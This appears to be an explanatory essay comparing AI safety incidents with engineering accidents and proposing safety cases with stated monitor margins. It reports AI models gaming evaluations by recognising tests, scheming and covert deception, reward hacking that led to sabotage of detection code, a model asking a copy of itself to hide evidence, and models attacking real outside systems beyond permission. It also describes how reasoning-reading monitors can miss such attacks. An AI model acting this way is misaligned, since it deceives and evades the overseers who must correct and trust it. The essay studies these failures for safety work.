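METR also found the obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches and reports it would probably catch worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported one incident in which a model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A problem with METR's argument is that both more faults and fewer faults can count as bad news. METR responds that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model misbehaves less or hides its misbehaviour better.

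### Models that recognize tests

The best evidence for this worry comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers could not count hidden agendas, so they counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task.

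"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" describes an experiment in which researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that different researchers had designed to be unlike the training. Covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. In separate conversations that resembled ordinary use, deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. The two measures use different methods, so the gap between a thirtyfold drop and a twofold one may not mean much.

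The models may have behaved better because they knew they were being tested. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. Both the training and ordinary training to improve the models' abilities had made the models more aware of tests.

The fall in o3's covert actions from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent could have happened without o3 becoming any more honest. Suppose the training had only taught it to recognize 97 percent of tests and behave perfectly in those. It would still take covert actions in 13 percent of the remaining 3 percent, which is about 0.4 percent of all tests. That is an extreme assumption, and the drop in the more ordinary conversations suggests that the training did some good. But we cannot tell from the 0.4 percent figure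 whether o3 became more honest or better at recognizing tests.

Regulators have dealt before with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleaner during it, and researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Investigators could find the software responsible because Volkswagen's engineers had written it deliberately. An AI model can learn to recognize a test without anyone programming it to, so there may be no comparable code to find.

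### Narrow training with wide effects

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class, although the code was the same, so an engineer could not have predicted the damage by inspecting the code alone.

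Reward hacking sometimes seems to have a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of it. The model scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment, the same as the comparison model. But later that year Anthropic tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. In 12 percent of trials, it tried to sabotage research code meant to detect such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it went on cheating but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

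The studies used different models and training methods, which may explain the difference. But a developer who sees reward hacking in a new model can't yet look up which result to expect.

Researchers have made some progress toward a mechanism. In the GPT-4o study, an internal pattern of activity that the researchers call a "toxic persona" became stronger after the reward-hacking training, even though the main test found nothing. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. The training also shifted that activity in similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated ones, which may partly explain why the effects spread. An internal measurement like this could eventually do the job of the ruler at NASA, but nobody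 yet knows what reading would be too high.

### One kind of breach, several causes

Anthropic's investigation of its own models' breaches of outside systems is the closest thing in AI to a detailed accident report. In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently believed they were attacking a simulation, basing this on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It later withdrew the claim as too strong. It reran the models from points in the original records, changed the evidence they saw, and checked whether their actions changed.

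Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no permission. A third model stopped on its own after realizing that the systems were real, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck rather than good judgement.

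A fix for one of these models might therefore do little for another. Clearer instructions would probably have helped Opus 4.7 but might not have helped Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's reasoning, and when it studied the model's internal activity, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. The company's tests before release also hadn't revealed anything this severe.

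Companies also replace models before anyone can study them for long. The shuttle's booster joint stayed much the same for almost five years, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to an interview reproduced in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. Evidence that one version is safe is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when both come from the same company.

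### Older cases without failure physics

The contrast with engineering is easy to exaggerate. NASA could measure the burns on the O-rings, but it understood the joint poorly, and much of the O-ring physics that now seems settled came from the investigation after the Challenger accident.

Software doesn't wear out, and it has never had a physical safety margin like an O-ring's. The code in AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machine hadn't worn between its installation and the sixth overdose, but engineers still made the machine safer, mainly by adding hardware that would stop the beam whatever the software did. Hospitals have also acted without knowing the mechanism behind a problem. An unusual death rate doesn't show why patients are dying, but it can justify suspending a type of operation while someone finds out.

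So the lack of a physical theory of failure doesn't justify developers having no limits. These replies answer the objections about unknown mechanisms and fast replacement well, but they answer the objection about models recognizing tests less well, because an O-ring could not detect a test and perform better during it.

AI developers also have a large advantage over NASA because they can repeat a failure thousands of times without killing anyone. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 breach as a test and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company is cautious about what the lower figure means because the test really was a simulation, and the models said so before doing harm.

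In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader attempt at repair, in which Claude worked as an automated researcher on ten known alignment failures, including deception. Claude found a fix for each without making the models less capable. The fixes also worked on tests that the company had held back, and on models more than four times larger. For deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. Anthropic calls this measure "safety headroom closed". If a model had deceived people in 20 percent of tests, closing 85 percent of the gap would reduce that to 3 percent.

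This is good evidence that developers can reduce a failure once they have a test for it, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to test. Before the breaches, for example, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

### The closest historical cases

Reward hacking is most like the gaming of the four-hour target at Stafford's A&E department, where staff moved patients just to "stop the clock". The figure improved without any improvement in care, which made it less useful for judging the department. Inspectors learned more by visiting, and an AI developer can similarly read a sample of the model's work instead of relying on the score.

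When an AI system acts beyond its authorization, the closest parallel is the Therac-25 fault. That fault appeared only in unusual conditions, testers could not reproduce it until they knew those conditions, and the first explanation was wrong or incomplete. The remedy is also similar, because cutting a test environment off from the internet works like an interlock. Anthropic believes the breaches would not have happened if its test environments had been cut off as intended.

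The best engineering match for AI deception is the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. An engineer called the sensor's test satisfactory, but only an independent measurement could have shown whether it worked. A model's report that it has finished a task needs the same kind of check.

Emergent misalignment resembles the effect of NASA's stronger leak check, which solved one problem but caused another by blowing holes in the putty. Engineers could look at the putty and trace the path of the gas, whereas researchers are only beginning to trace causes inside a model.

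### What a stated margin would look like

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November it had introduced them, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it outside research, and again before public release.

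One objection is that safety cases suit an aircraft, which has many parts that engineers understand, better than a model that nobody fully understands and that might work against the people checking it. In a 2024 sketch of a possible safety case, Anthropic imagined developers who could not rule out that their model was deliberately underperforming on tests. Those developers can't rely on the model's good behaviour in tests, but they can still set a safety margin for the safeguards around it.

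Suppose a company plans a million internal sessions and decides beforehand to accept at most ten serious unauthorized actions that its monitor misses. If the model attempts one such action in every 1,000 sessions, it will make 1,000 attempts, so the monitor may miss at most 1 percent. By the rule of three, the company would have to stage about 300 attempts and catch every one to support that figure with 95 percent confidence. One miss would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 percent, or 16 missed actions, and the model would fail. As with the O-ring limit, anyone could see that the result was outside the margin.

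The calculation is reliable only if the staged attempts resemble real ones. In Anthropic's reconstruction, monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because they also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The same bad reasoning would have caused both the attack and the miss, so a monitor that caught 300 ordinary attempts might miss nearly all attempts of that kind. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A safety case should count these monitors separately.

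The company would also need a limit on how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI has recommended that developers track this rate and set thresholds that block a model from proceeding. This is sensible, but the measured rate is a minimum because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. The margin should expire whenever the company changes the model, its tools or the monitor.

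In December 2026 OpenAI proposed basing industry-wide capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity is more like the pressure in a booster than the damage to an O-ring. It may show when a model needs stronger safeguards, but not whether the safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI proposes judging their strength by how well people can monitor the model, which is much closer to the margin in the example.
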